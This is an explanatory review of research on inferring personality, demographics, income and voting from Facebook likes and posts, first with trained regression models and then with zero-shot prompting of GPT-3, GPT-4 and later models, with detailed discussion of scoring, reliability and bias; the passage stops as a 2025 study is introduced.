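# How accurately language models infer stable psychological traits from ordinary dialogue

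## Personality traits and how the accuracy of a guess is measured

Personality inference means estimating a person's lasting psychological characteristics from what they say, write or do. People do this to one another constantly, and psychologists have spent about a century studying how accurate they are. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it too. Given a few pages of someone's writing, a model can estimate how outgoing or anxious the writer is, how old they are and how they vote, without being trained specifically for the task.

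How good those estimates are depends on what counts as the right answer and how errors are scored. A guesser with 60% accuracy may be impressive, or may be doing worse than one that gives the same answer for everyone.

### Traits and passing states

Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, use the American Psychological Association's definition of personality: "individual differences in characteristic patterns of thinking, feeling, and behaving". "Characteristic" here means that a trait is what someone typically does, averaged over many situations and a long time, so a talkative person can still have a silent evening. Mood, fatigue, illness and bursts of motivation are states, which affect behaviour temporarily. States make it harder to judge traits from text. A message sent at two in the morning after an argument, for example, reflects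 the writer's state much more than their traits, and a reader who concludes from it that the writer is neurotic may be mistaking a temporary state for a trait.

Traits can be stable without being fixed, because people can keep their places relative to one another while the group's average changes. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports both patterns. Medical students' scores in their first and sixth years had an average correlation of .56 (0 means no relation between two sets of scores, 1 a perfect one), while their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift. This limits how well a text from six years ago can indicate a student's current traits, since even the exact old score would be only a moderate guide to the new one.

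*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) with data on 178,503 people, found that people's rank order on a trait becomes more stable until young adulthood, with little further increase after age 25. Traits can fairly be called stable over months and years, but the rank order mostly changes over a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of 14-year-olds with ratings of the same people 63 years later, and the strongest correlation, for stability of moods, was .26. Different people did the rating at each age, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat.

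### The Big Five and their questionnaires

Most of this research describes personality with the Big Five, a set of five broad dimensions. Someone high in openness might go to see a film in a language they don't speak, and someone high in conscientiousness might file a tax return a month early. An extraverted person might chat to the next person in the queue, and an agreeable one might give a rude waiter the benefit of the doubt. Someone high in neuroticism might lie awake over an email that said only "call me tomorrow". Researchers often score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability. Each dimension is a sliding scale with most people somewhere near the middle, so a label like "introvert" loses information.

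The usual way to find someone's position on a trait is to ask them. Soto and John built a questionnaire of 60 short phrases, twelve for each trait, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017). Respondents rate each phrase from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half the phrases describe the low end of the trait, so the scorer reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6.

Sociability is one of the three narrower "facets" of extraversion. It has four phrases, two about being outgoing and talkative and two about being quiet and shy. If someone answers 4 and 5 to the outgoing pair and 2 and 3 to the quiet pair, the flipped answers for the quiet pair are 4 and 3, so the score is (4 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 4.0. Among 1,000 website visitors who took the BFI-2, the average sociability score was 2.95 and the standard deviation was 1.05, so this person is one standard deviation above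 average. The full extraversion score is calculated the same way, by averaging twelve phrases. Flipping also corrects for people who agree with everything, because someone who answers 4 to all four sociability phrases scores (4 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3, the midpoint of the scale.

A score is only useful if it is reliable, meaning that repeated measurement gives much the same result. Researchers check internal consistency, which is how well the items of a scale agree with one another, and retest reliability, which is the correlation between scores from two sittings. For the BFI-2, internal consistency averages .87, and retest reliability averages .80 after eight weeks.

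Sixty questions is a lot to ask of an online volunteer, so many studies use a shorter questionnaire. *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007) presented the BFI-10, which has two items per trait. Each trait score averages only two answers, so it is noisier. In *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education*, internal consistency ranged from .35 for agreeableness to .55 for extraversion. *Who feels like they belong?*, which gave the BFI-10 to college students, reports only .22 for openness at the first sitting, and retest figures between .53 and .69 across the traits. *Teacher Personality Predicts Emotional Well-Being and Academic Achievement in Students* cites better retest figures from other work, ranging from .65 to .87 over six to eight weeks. The developers of the BFI-2 offer 30-item and 15-item versions,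 but on Colby College's page *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* they recommend the full form for most studies.

Kyllonen and Kell give a practical reason for relying on self-reports. Typical behaviour plays out over months, which is too long to observe in a laboratory, but people are present for all of their own behaviour. Kyllonen and Kell also point out that self-reports, strictly speaking, measure self-concept. So when a study reports that a model inferred personality "accurately", it nearly always means that the model's guess resembled the person's own description.

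### Other targets, and guessing without training

People can report their age, sex and country of residence with hardly any measurement error, unlike their personality traits. They also often state these facts in conversation or come close to it, which they almost never do with an agreeableness score. For example, a post about a thirtieth school reunion reveals the writer's approximate age.

Political alignment is somewhere in between. People know how they voted, but a researcher still has to decide whether the target is a party, a left-right label or a point on a scale, and whether to include people in the middle. Leaving them out makes guessing easier. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* followed adults and adolescents over time and concluded that political attitudes do not simply grow out of the Big Five.

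In zero-shot inference, a researcher gives a general language model some text, describes the trait, and asks for an estimate, say a number from 1 to 5. Unlike a model trained for the task, it is given no examples that pair other people's writing with their known scores. This approach is cheap and needs no training data, but the model's numbers aren't calibrated to the questionnaire's, so its 4 for extraversion may not correspond to a 4 on the BFI-2.

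### Scoring guesses on a scale

The correlation, r, avoids that mismatch. To compute it, researchers convert each set of scores to standard deviations above or below its own average, multiply each person's two values together, and average the products. If people with high guesses tend to have high questionnaire scores, the products are mostly positive and r approaches 1. The conversion removes any difference in level, so a model that rates everybody a full point too high can still reach r = 1. This makes r suitable for judging how well a model ranks people, but not how accurately it estimates any one person's score.

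Squaring r gives the share of variance explained: the portion of the differences between people that a straight-line prediction from the guesses would account for. An r of .30 explains 9%. Most readers have no feel for what that means, so it helps to translate r into a simpler task, which is to say whether someone is in the upper or lower half of the population. When both sets of scores follow the normal bell curve,

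chance of the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reason is geometric. Two normal scores with correlation r behave like the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where r is the cosine of the angle between the lines. The shadows land on opposite sides of zero only if the arrow points into one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle, and what remains is the formula.

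| r | Correct half | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| .12 | 54% | 1% |
| .30 | 60% | 9% |
| .44 | 64.5% | 19% |
| .80 | 80% | 64% |

The bottom row shows the BFI-2's retest reliability. If people take the 60-item questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart, about one in five will switch between the upper and lower halves of scores, mostly people close to the middle, so a guesser should not expect an error rate much below one in five.

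These percentages are averages over everybody, and guesses are more accurate when the inferred score is extreme. At r = .30, a person whose inferred score is two standard deviations above the mean has about a 74% chance of actually being in the upper half.

### Scoring guesses between categories

For a party or an age band, the natural measure is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, which is the score from guessing at random or always naming the most common class. Suppose a model is right about 60% of people. If it is choosing between two parties of equal size, random guessing would score 50%, so 60% is a small improvement. If it is choosing among five equally common age bands, random guessing would score 20%, so 60% is a strong result. If 80% of the people in the sample support one party, always naming that party would score 80%,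 which is better than the model.

The F1 score makes the lazy strategy visible. For each class it combines precision (of the people the guesser put in the class, how many belong there) with recall (of the people who belong there, how many the guesser found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a small class counts as much as a big one. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. Here is how they treat two guessers facing 1,000 people, of whom 800 support the larger party and 200 the smaller:

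| | Always names the larger party | Makes a real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 800 | 800 | 600 |
| Correct among the 200 | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| F1, larger party | .89 | .83 |
| F1, smaller party | 0 | .55 |
| Macro F1 | .44 | .69 |
| Weighted F1 | .71 | .77 |

The second guesser names the smaller party 350 times and is right 150 times, a precision of .43. It finds 150 of that party's 200 supporters, a recall of .75, which gives an F1 of .55. Its accuracy is lower than that of the first guesser, which always names the larger party, but its macro F1 is much higher because the first guesser never finds a supporter of the smaller party. Their weighted F1 scores are close, so a weighted F1 of .71 can sound respectable even when the guesser gives the same answer for everyone.

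### How a short questionnaire lowers the ceiling

A poor correlation can also be the questionnaire's fault. Random error in either set of scores pulls r towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the guesses × reliability of the questionnaire)

The same guesser scores lower against a less reliable questionnaire. A guesser with a true r of 1 and no noise of its own would score √.80 = .89 against the BFI-2, which has a retest reliability of .80. It would score √.53 = .73 against the BFI-10, using the lowest retest figure from the college students, .53. A more realistic guesser, with a true r of .50 and a reliability of .80, would score .40 against the BFI-2 and .33 against those BFI-10 scores.

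Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate what r would have been without the noise, but the estimate depends heavily on which reliability they use. If the observed r is .30, dividing it by the square root of the BFI-10's average retest reliability, which *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions* gives as .75, raises it to .35. Dividing instead by the square root of that study's internal consistency for agreeableness, .35, raises it to .51. The smaller correction is safer because the two items for each trait were chosen to cover different aspects of it, so they were not expected to agree closely. There is also a good case for correcting only for noise in the questionnaire, because anyone who uses the guesses also gets the noise in them.

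### How well people do

The obvious comparison for a machine's guess is another person's. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined results from 263 independent samples covering 44,178 people whom others had rated. These are the average correlations between a person's self-rating and the rating of one other person, with no correction for unreliability:

| Trait | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
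|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .20 | .12 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .18 | .13 |
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .24 | .22 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .23 | .09 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .14 | .08 |

Friends place someone in the correct half of the population on a trait 59 to 63% of the time, depending on the trait, and strangers do so 53 to 57% of the time. Spouses reach a correlation of .50 for extraversion, which means they are right two times in three. Friends don't do much better than a computer that reaches r = .40.

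Closeness seems to matter more than exposure. Colleagues see each other all week and still know little about each other's emotional stability. Connelly and Ones explain the pattern with a model by the psychologist David Funder, in which an accurate judgment takes four steps: the person does something relevant to the trait, and the observer is in a position to see it, notices it, and interprets it correctly. People show extraversion to everyone but mostly worry in private. Even friends find agreeableness hard to judge, perhaps because how likable someone seems depends so much on the observer. The same four steps apply to a model reading text, and a person asking for help with a spreadsheet may well do nothing relevant to the trait.

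Estimates of human accuracy also vary. For friends rating extraversion, Connelly and Ones report a correlation of .40 as observed, .51 after correcting for retest unreliability, and .70 after correcting for disagreement between raters. The last figure estimates what a perfect panel of friends would achieve, and no single friend gets near it. Soto and John found an average self-peer correlation of .56 for 184 students, but 30% of the peers were romantic partners. Whether a computer appears to judge personality better than a friend can therefore depend on which friends are sampled and which correction is used.

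Strangers agree less about a person's traits when they have only text to judge from. Correlations between two strangers' ratings ranged from .09 for emotional stability to .23 for extraversion when they had seen only the person's writing or electronic messages, and from .28 to .48 when they had watched and heard the person doing something. The text figures come from three or four small samples per trait, all of which predate chatbots capable of attempting the task.

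## Predicting traits from Facebook likes and posts with trained models

Years before chatbots could attempt the task, researchers trained statistical models to estimate personality from Facebook data. Most of that work used data from a Facebook app called myPersonality, which roughly 4.5 million people installed between 2007 and 2012, according to *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014). Users took psychological questionnaires, shared the results with friends and agreed to let researchers use their answers anonymously. Some also gave the app access to their likes or posts. Researchers therefore had questionnaire scores for tens of thousands of people, along with long records of everyday behaviour that hadn't been produced for a study.

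### From likes to a trait score

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried to predict the traits of 58,466 of these volunteers, all from the United States, using only their likes. A like is a click that shows approval, and the volunteers had liked bands, films, brands, politicians and many jokes.

The analysis started with a table that had one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 likes. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. About 10 million of the roughly 3.3 billion cells held a 1, so 99.7% of the table was zeros. A model fitted directly to this table would have almost as many weights as there were people, so it would end up fitting coincidences in the data.

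So they shrank the table with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that approximates a large table as a product of smaller ones:

M ≈ U S Vᵀ

M is the table of likes. V holds each like's weight on each of 100 components, U holds each person's value on each component, and S holds how much each component contributes to M. Apart from a scaling factor, a person's value on a component is the sum of the weights of everything they liked. If people who like one heavy metal band tend to like others, those bands get similar weights, and two metal fans can have similar values even if they have no band in common. This step doesn't use the questionnaires, so the components have no names and needn't correspond to anything a psychologist would recognise.

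The next step was an ordinary regression, which finds the weights that best turn the 100 values into the known answer:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each trait needs its own set of weights. For attributes with two values, such as gender, Kosinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. They cut the number of components to 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and whether the person's parents had stayed together, because fewer people had given that information.

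Finally, they tested the model on people it had not been fitted to. They split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the regression on nine, used it to predict the traits of the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. This test is needed because a model with enough weights can predict almost perfectly for the people it was fitted to and still be useless for anyone else.

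Only some of the strongest predictors have an obvious connection to the trait. Liking "The Colbert Report" or "Science" predicted high intelligence, but so did liking "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries". Hello Kitty fans tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. A model can use such patterns without an explanation for them, as long as enough people share them.

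### Why gender came out better than agreeableness

For attributes with two values, Kosinski and colleagues scored the model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of random pairs, one person from each group, that the model ranks correctly. For gender, the model is correct if it rates the woman in a pair as more likely to be female than the man. Guessing scores 50%. The model scored 95% for distinguishing African American from white users, 93% for women from men, 88% for gay from straight men, 85% for Democrats from Republicans, and 82% for Christians from Muslims. Its lowest score was 60%, for predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

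The personality results were correlations with scores on a 20-item questionnaire, and they look much weaker, at .43 for openness, .40 for extraversion and about .30 for the other three traits. The correlation was .75 for age and .17 for satisfaction with life.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring. The arcsine formula that gives the chance of placing someone in the correct half of the population also gives the chance of ranking two random people correctly, because the difference between their predicted scores correlates with the difference between their true scores at the same r. At r = .43, the model picks the more open of two people 64% of the time. But two random people may hardly differ in openness, whereas a man and a woman are always in different groups. If one person is a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below, the model ranks them correctly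 about 75% of the time. This is a fairer comparison with gender, but the model is still less accurate on personality.

The same likes predict age far better than openness, even though both are numbers on a scale, so the rest of the gap is real. One likely cause is the questionnaire. Kosinski and colleagues put the retest reliability of their short openness scale at only .50. They concluded that likes are about as informative about openness as the test score itself. This is true in the sense that a second sitting of the test would predict the first about as well as likes do, but that is a modest standard. A perfect prediction of someone's openness would correlate at √.50 = .71 with their score on that scale. Dividing the .43 correlation for likes by .71 gives .61, which is still lower than the correlation for age. For the other traits, the correlations were only about half the questionnaires'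 retest reliability.

People's likes are also tied much more closely to their social group than to their temperament. Liking "Barack Obama" comes close to stating a party, and no like indicates agreeableness as directly. Less obvious likes can also indicate a person's group. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", each only weak evidence.

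The labels also made the task easier. The researchers assigned ethnicity by looking at profile pictures, and the 95% figure covers only the two largest groups. Political views came from a profile field that 9,752 people, about one user in six, had filled in, and the model only had to separate liberals from conservatives. Park and colleagues looked at the same field for 756 myPersonality users and found that 18% had called themselves moderate.

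An AUC is also easy to mistake for the percentage of people classified correctly. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 85% corresponds to about 77% correct when the groups are equally large. For rare attributes, most positive predictions may well be wrong even when the AUC is high. In this sample, 43 of every 1,000 men were labelled gay. With an AUC of 88% and a cutoff midway between the groups, the model would flag 34 of those 43 men and also 194 straight men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be straight. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could endanger a person even when they are wrong.

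### Computers against friends and spouses

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared a computer's personality estimates from Facebook likes with ratings by people who knew the user, measuring how well each correlated with the user's own questionnaire scores. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse.

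These numbers are roughly consistent with older research on human judges. In the results Marengo and Montag later collected, the computer's correlations ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .51 for openness and averaged .43. In Connelly and Ones's pooled data, the correlations averaged across the five traits are .20 for colleagues, .35 for friends and .43 for family. The claim that a computer can match a relative at guessing questionnaire scores is therefore reasonably well supported.

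Most people had not supplied that many likes, however. The university put the average at 227 likes per user, but a few people with very many likes can raise an average considerably. In the 2013 sample, the mean was 170 and the median was only 68, just short of the number the computer needed to beat a friend.

The comparison with friends also favoured the computer because myPersonality asked friends to rate a user with just ten questions, two per trait. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison using a model that predicted traits from people's posts. Among 745 users, the model's predictions had an average correlation of .39 with self-reports, compared with .32 for friends' ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. Park and colleagues thought the two-question scales had probably lowered the friends' correlation, since studies of well-acquainted raters often find correlations between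 .40 and .60.

The computer also had the advantage of learning from the self-reports of thousands of other people. It was therefore fitted to predict how people describe themselves, including any tendency to flatter themselves, while a spouse has no such training. If a wife rates her husband as less agreeable than he rates himself, her rating counts as an error, even if everyone who has met him would agree with her. Youyou and colleagues therefore showed that likes can predict a self-description better than a friend's quick rating can. They also found that the computer's judgments predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than acquaintances' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than people's own questionnaire scores. So the computer's estimates contain information beyond the self-description, though part of that may come from age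 or social group, which likes also reveal. These results don't show that a computer understands someone better than their friends do.

### The language of posts

Likes are a crude record, and people's posts should contain more information about their traits. Researchers have traditionally studied text by counting words in categories that psychologists drew up in advance. The best-known program for this, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), had 64 categories in its 2007 version, such as family, anger and articles. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) instead took their words from the posts themselves. They collected 15.4 million status updates from about 75,000 myPersonality users, each of whom had written at least 1,000 words, and counted the 24,530 words and short phrases that at least 1% of users had used. They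 added 2,000 "topics", clusters of words that a program had grouped because they tend to appear in the same messages.

They fitted the models on three quarters of the users and tested them on the rest:

| | LIWC categories | Words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (accuracy) | 78.4% | 91.9% |
| Age (r) | .65 | .84 |
| Openness (r) | .29 | .42 |
| Extraversion (r) | .27 | .38 |
| Conscientiousness (r) | .29 | .35 |
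| Agreeableness (r) | .25 | .31 |
| Neuroticism (r) | .21 | .31 |

The gender figure is the percentage of users classified correctly. Since 62% of the users were women, always answering "female" would have scored 62%. Adding the hand-made LIWC categories to the full set of words did not improve any of the predictions.

Many of the words associated with each trait were unsurprising. Extraverts wrote about parties, introverts wrote about computers, and people high in neuroticism were "sick of" things. Introverts' interest in anime and manga was surprising. Emotionally stable people wrote more about sport, holidays and church, though the study can't establish whether an active life makes people more stable or the reverse.

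Schwartz and colleagues also explained why other studies reported personality results that looked far better. Some had sorted people into high and low scorers and dropped everyone in between, and when Schwartz and colleagues did the same, their own accuracy rose to match. But such a model can't be used on a new person without first knowing that the person isn't in the middle. The same caution applies to earlier work on the Big Five, for which *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) lists accuracies of 65 to 94%. Readers can't compare those figures with a correlation of .38 unless they know where each study cut the scale and whom it kept.

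Park and colleagues refined the language model and tested it more thoroughly. They fitted it on 66,732 users and tested it on another 4,824. For each trait, they dropped words with little or no relation to it, compressed the rest into 5,106 components, and fitted a ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to limit the influence of chance patterns. The correlations with self-reports were .43 for openness, .42 for extraversion, .37 for conscientiousness, and .35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism, averaging .38.

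The average correlation was .41 among users who had answered 100 questions on the questionnaire and .34 among those who had answered 20. Attenuation would produce this kind of difference, but different people took the two versions, and those willing to answer 100 questions may also write more revealing posts.

Park and colleagues also found that the model's estimates of different traits correlated with one another at .29 on average, ignoring signs, compared with .19 for the questionnaire scores. Five estimates from posts therefore carry less separate information than five questionnaire scores. The estimates also matched some narrower facets of the traits poorly. For 348 users who had taken a much longer questionnaire, the model's estimate of conscientiousness correlated at only .08 with cautiousness, one of the facets of that trait. This may be because cautious people reveal less on Facebook.

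### The pooled estimates

Two meta-analyses give context for these results. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) covered several platforms and found correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) included only Facebook studies with models that made predictions for individual people. Across 23 studies, the pooled correlation was .34 (95% confidence interval .26 to .43).

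| | Likes: Kosinski and colleagues | Likes: Youyou and colleagues | Posts: Schwartz and colleagues | Posts: Park and colleagues | Pooled: Azucar and colleagues | Pooled: Marengo and Montag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .51 | .42 | .43 | .39 | .38 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .42 | .35 | .37 | .35 | .34 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .45 | .38 | .42 | .40 | .39 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .38 | .31 | .35 | .29 | .28 |
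| Neuroticism | .30 | .40 | .31 | .35 | .33 | .33 |

The columns agree closely, but they draw on much of the same data. Of the 23 studies in the later meta-analysis, 17 used myPersonality data, and 16 came from the set that Azucar and colleagues had already gathered. The agreement mostly shows that different teams get similar results from the same volunteers. Only four studies in the later meta-analysis had data sets entirely of their own, and their results for single traits ranged so widely, from -.16 to .77, that they give almost no indication of how accurate the predictions are.

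Models did better when they combined several kinds of data, such as likes and posts, or when they included demographic details like age and gender. A model given demographic details may therefore be partly predicting the average personality of a group, such as women in their thirties, rather than traits particular to the individual.

A model whose predictions correlate at .34 with trait scores places people in the correct half of the population 61% of the time. Marengo and Montag concluded that this correlation is too weak for assessing individuals but may be useful for describing groups. That seems right, because an error rate of about 39% is acceptable when an advertiser chooses between two audiences but not when an employer chooses between two applicants.

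### Income and votes

The same methods also predict income, which personality questionnaires don't measure. For *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,623 Americans through a paid survey panel and asked them what they had earned the year before. Predictions from likes correlated with reported income at .27, predictions from posts at .41, and predictions from both together at .43. People with higher incomes wrote about holidays, flights and airports, while those with lower incomes used more slang, swear words and phrases such as "I need".

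For comparison, Matz and colleagues built a model from age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the person's zip code, which reached a correlation of .42. Facebook activity was thus about as informative as these six variables, and much of the information was the same. Adding posts to the six variables raised the correlation to .48, while adding likes left it at .42. Privacy is still a concern because many people who would never tell a stranger their salary post publicly every day.

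How well a model predicts voting depends heavily on having the right evidence. In *Parsimonious data*, Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) tried to predict which party people in Denmark would vote for. Nine parties had seats in the Danish parliament at the time, whereas Americans mostly choose between two. The researchers used only likes on Facebook posts by politicians and parties, from 659 survey respondents who had liked at least one such post. They compared their predictions with those of a model built from survey answers about people's background, values and opinions.

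| Evidence | Correct party out of nine | Correct side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Most recent political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| Two years of political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| Two years, people with at least 7 political likes | 70.8% | 96% |

A single like on a politician's post predicted party somewhat better than the whole survey did. Random guessing among the nine parties would be right 11% of the time, and always naming the largest party would be right more often than that. The last column shows that predictions that got the party wrong more than half the time still got the political side right four times in five. High reported accuracy for "political orientation" may therefore partly reflect how broad the categories were.

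Liking a party's posts is also close to announcing a vote, so predicting the vote from those likes reveals little that was hidden. The method works only for people who like political posts, and the politics of someone who keeps their views off Facebook are much harder to infer. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that 23% of Danes had liked a political post in those two years, and these people are probably more politically active than the rest.

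### What the models needed, and what became of the data

All of these models depended on data from many people whose answers were already known. Schwartz and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by repeating their search for gendered words on smaller random samples. They found no reliable differences with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000. Gender is easy to predict, so personality presumably needs at least as many people. The income study's 2,623 people were too few to build components from 855,000 different likes, so Matz and colleagues used the larger myPersonality data set.

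This work produced a model for only one trait on one platform. A regression fitted to likes can't be applied to an email, because an email contains no likes. A model fitted to status updates can be run on other text, but its weights reflect how people wrote on Facebook around 2010, and Schwartz and colleagues cautioned that results would probably differ in other settings. Accuracy also depends on language. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies and found that nearly all the work on gender used English. In one exception, models for tweets predicted gender correctly 87% of the time in Turkish but only 63% of the time in Japanese. Researchers have since tried zero-shot inference, which needs no labelled examples, on the same kind of Facebook posts.

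Hinds and Joinson describe the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from about 87 million Facebook accounts without their owners' explicit consent, supposedly to target advertisements in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. The firm boasted of holding "4–5,000 data points on every American", and Kristensen and colleagues write that it had drawn on the 2013 study of likes. None of this shows that the firm's predictions were accurate, and whether advertisements matched to personality persuade anyone is a separate question.

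Facebook responded by restricting what outside apps could collect, which made it much harder to build another myPersonality. Researchers have continued to use data they already had. *Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language* used data from 154,000 Facebook users who had taken a personality questionnaire and shared their posts. It excluded their friends' data because only the users had consented.

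## Scoring personality from written text without training

An early attempt to score personality without training data produced poor results. In *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an older language model than ChatGPT, 20 Facebook posts from each of 142 Americans who had also taken a short personality questionnaire. They divided people into high and low scorers on each trait and asked GPT-3 which group each person belonged to.

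With a plain prompt, GPT-3's macro F1 averaged .400 across the five traits. Adding two statements from the questionnaire to the prompt raised it to .454. Always choosing the more common group scored .379, and Park and colleagues' trained model scored .518. Flipping a coin would have scored close to .50. GPT-3 scored lower because it gave one-sided answers, rating most people high in openness and low in neuroticism. Its plain-prompt score for neuroticism was .333, the same as giving everyone one answer. When V Ganesan and colleagues asked for low, medium or high instead, the average fell to .230, below the roughly .33 expected from random guessing.

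Despite these scores, GPT-3 may have extracted some information about the writers. A model that labels nearly everyone as open may still rate some people as more open than others, but a choice between "high" and "low" hides those differences. Asking for a number and scoring the answers by correlation reveals them.

### Two hundred posts and a plain prompt

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to score personality from written text without training them for the task. Both models are now obsolete, but later studies have kept much of the procedure.

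Peters and Matz randomly sampled 1,000 adults in the myPersonality data who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. Their average age was 24, and 63% were women. Peters and Matz took each person's 200 most recent updates, about 3,400 words per person. This was more than they could send the models at once, so they split the updates into ten chunks of 20.

Peters and Matz sent each chunk with the same short prompt, which began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions". The prompt told the model to consider how personality might show in what people post, and to reply with only a number from 1 to 5 for each trait. It didn't define the traits or give examples. They ran every chunk three times, so each person's score on a trait was the average of 30 ratings.

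These are the correlations with the questionnaire scores:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .28 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .26 |
| Extraversion | .29 | .32 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .32 |
| Neuroticism | .26 | .29 |
| Average | .27 | .31 |

GPT-4 did slightly better on every trait, though any one difference could be due to chance. At r = .31, it would place people in the correct half of the population 60% of the time. Peters and Matz describe this as similar to the accuracy of trained models, which is a little generous, because Park and colleagues' model reached .41, or 63% in the correct half, among users who had taken a 100-item questionnaire. However, Peters and Matz needed only a prompt and no training data.

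Rating more updates improved accuracy, but most of the correlations were close to their maximum well before the models had rated all 200. The correlation for conscientiousness levelled off earliest. A single chunk of 20 updates already gave much of the accuracy.

### Larger errors for men

The models' scores were further from the questionnaire scores for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. On extraversion, however, GPT-4's errors were larger for women.

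Women in the sample rated themselves as more agreeable than men did by about 0.15 standard deviations, going by the test statistics that Peters and Matz report, but in GPT-4's scores the gap was about 0.9 standard deviations. Both models also rated people as less agreeable than people rated themselves, so their scores for men were especially far from the men's own answers. Women reported clearly higher neuroticism than men, but the models' neuroticism scores hardly differed by gender.

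The gender bias did not make the models noticeably worse at ranking men. Correlations did not differ significantly between men and women, and the overall correlations barely changed when Peters and Matz removed the gender gap from the models' scores. The bias therefore matters much more when comparing a man with a woman than when comparing two men. Age made less difference. GPT-3.5 had larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4 did not.

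For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings by Facebook friends, who had answered ten questions each. The friends' ratings correlated at .30 on average with the users' self-reports, about the same as the models' scores did. Peters and Matz concluded that the models were on a par with human observers, but 68 people are too few to establish that, because a correlation of .30 in a sample this size has a 95% confidence interval from about .07 to .50. The short questionnaire again lowered the friends' correlation.

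GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' ratings at .28 on average. For conscientiousness, the models' scores agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' self-ratings. The models and the friends may have based their ratings on the same public behaviour and made the same errors in interpreting it.

### How much averaging helps

Averaging is the main way to get more out of a zero-shot model, and its benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n ratings of each person. Each set of ratings correlates with the questionnaire at r, and any two sets correlate with each other at ρ. The correlation between the averaged rating and the questionnaire is then

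r of the average = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Averaging preserves what the ratings have in common and shrinks the rest. The variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single rating, and dividing by the square root of this fraction gives the formula. If the ratings are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging changes nothing.

Repeating a prompt gains little because the repeated ratings are so similar. In Peters and Matz's data, they correlated at about .9 for most traits, so averaging three would multiply r by only 1.04. Ratings of different chunks of text should agree much less, because each chunk contains different evidence. If ratings of any two chunks correlated at .3 and one chunk alone reached r = .19, five chunks would reach .29, ten would reach .31, and an unlimited number only .35. These diminishing returns would explain why the second hundred posts added so little.

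Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested all three kinds of averaging. They gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italians, mostly aged 18 to 25. They sent each year's posts as one prompt, ran each prompt ten times, and compared the averaged ratings with scores from a ten-item questionnaire. The correlations all control for sex and age.

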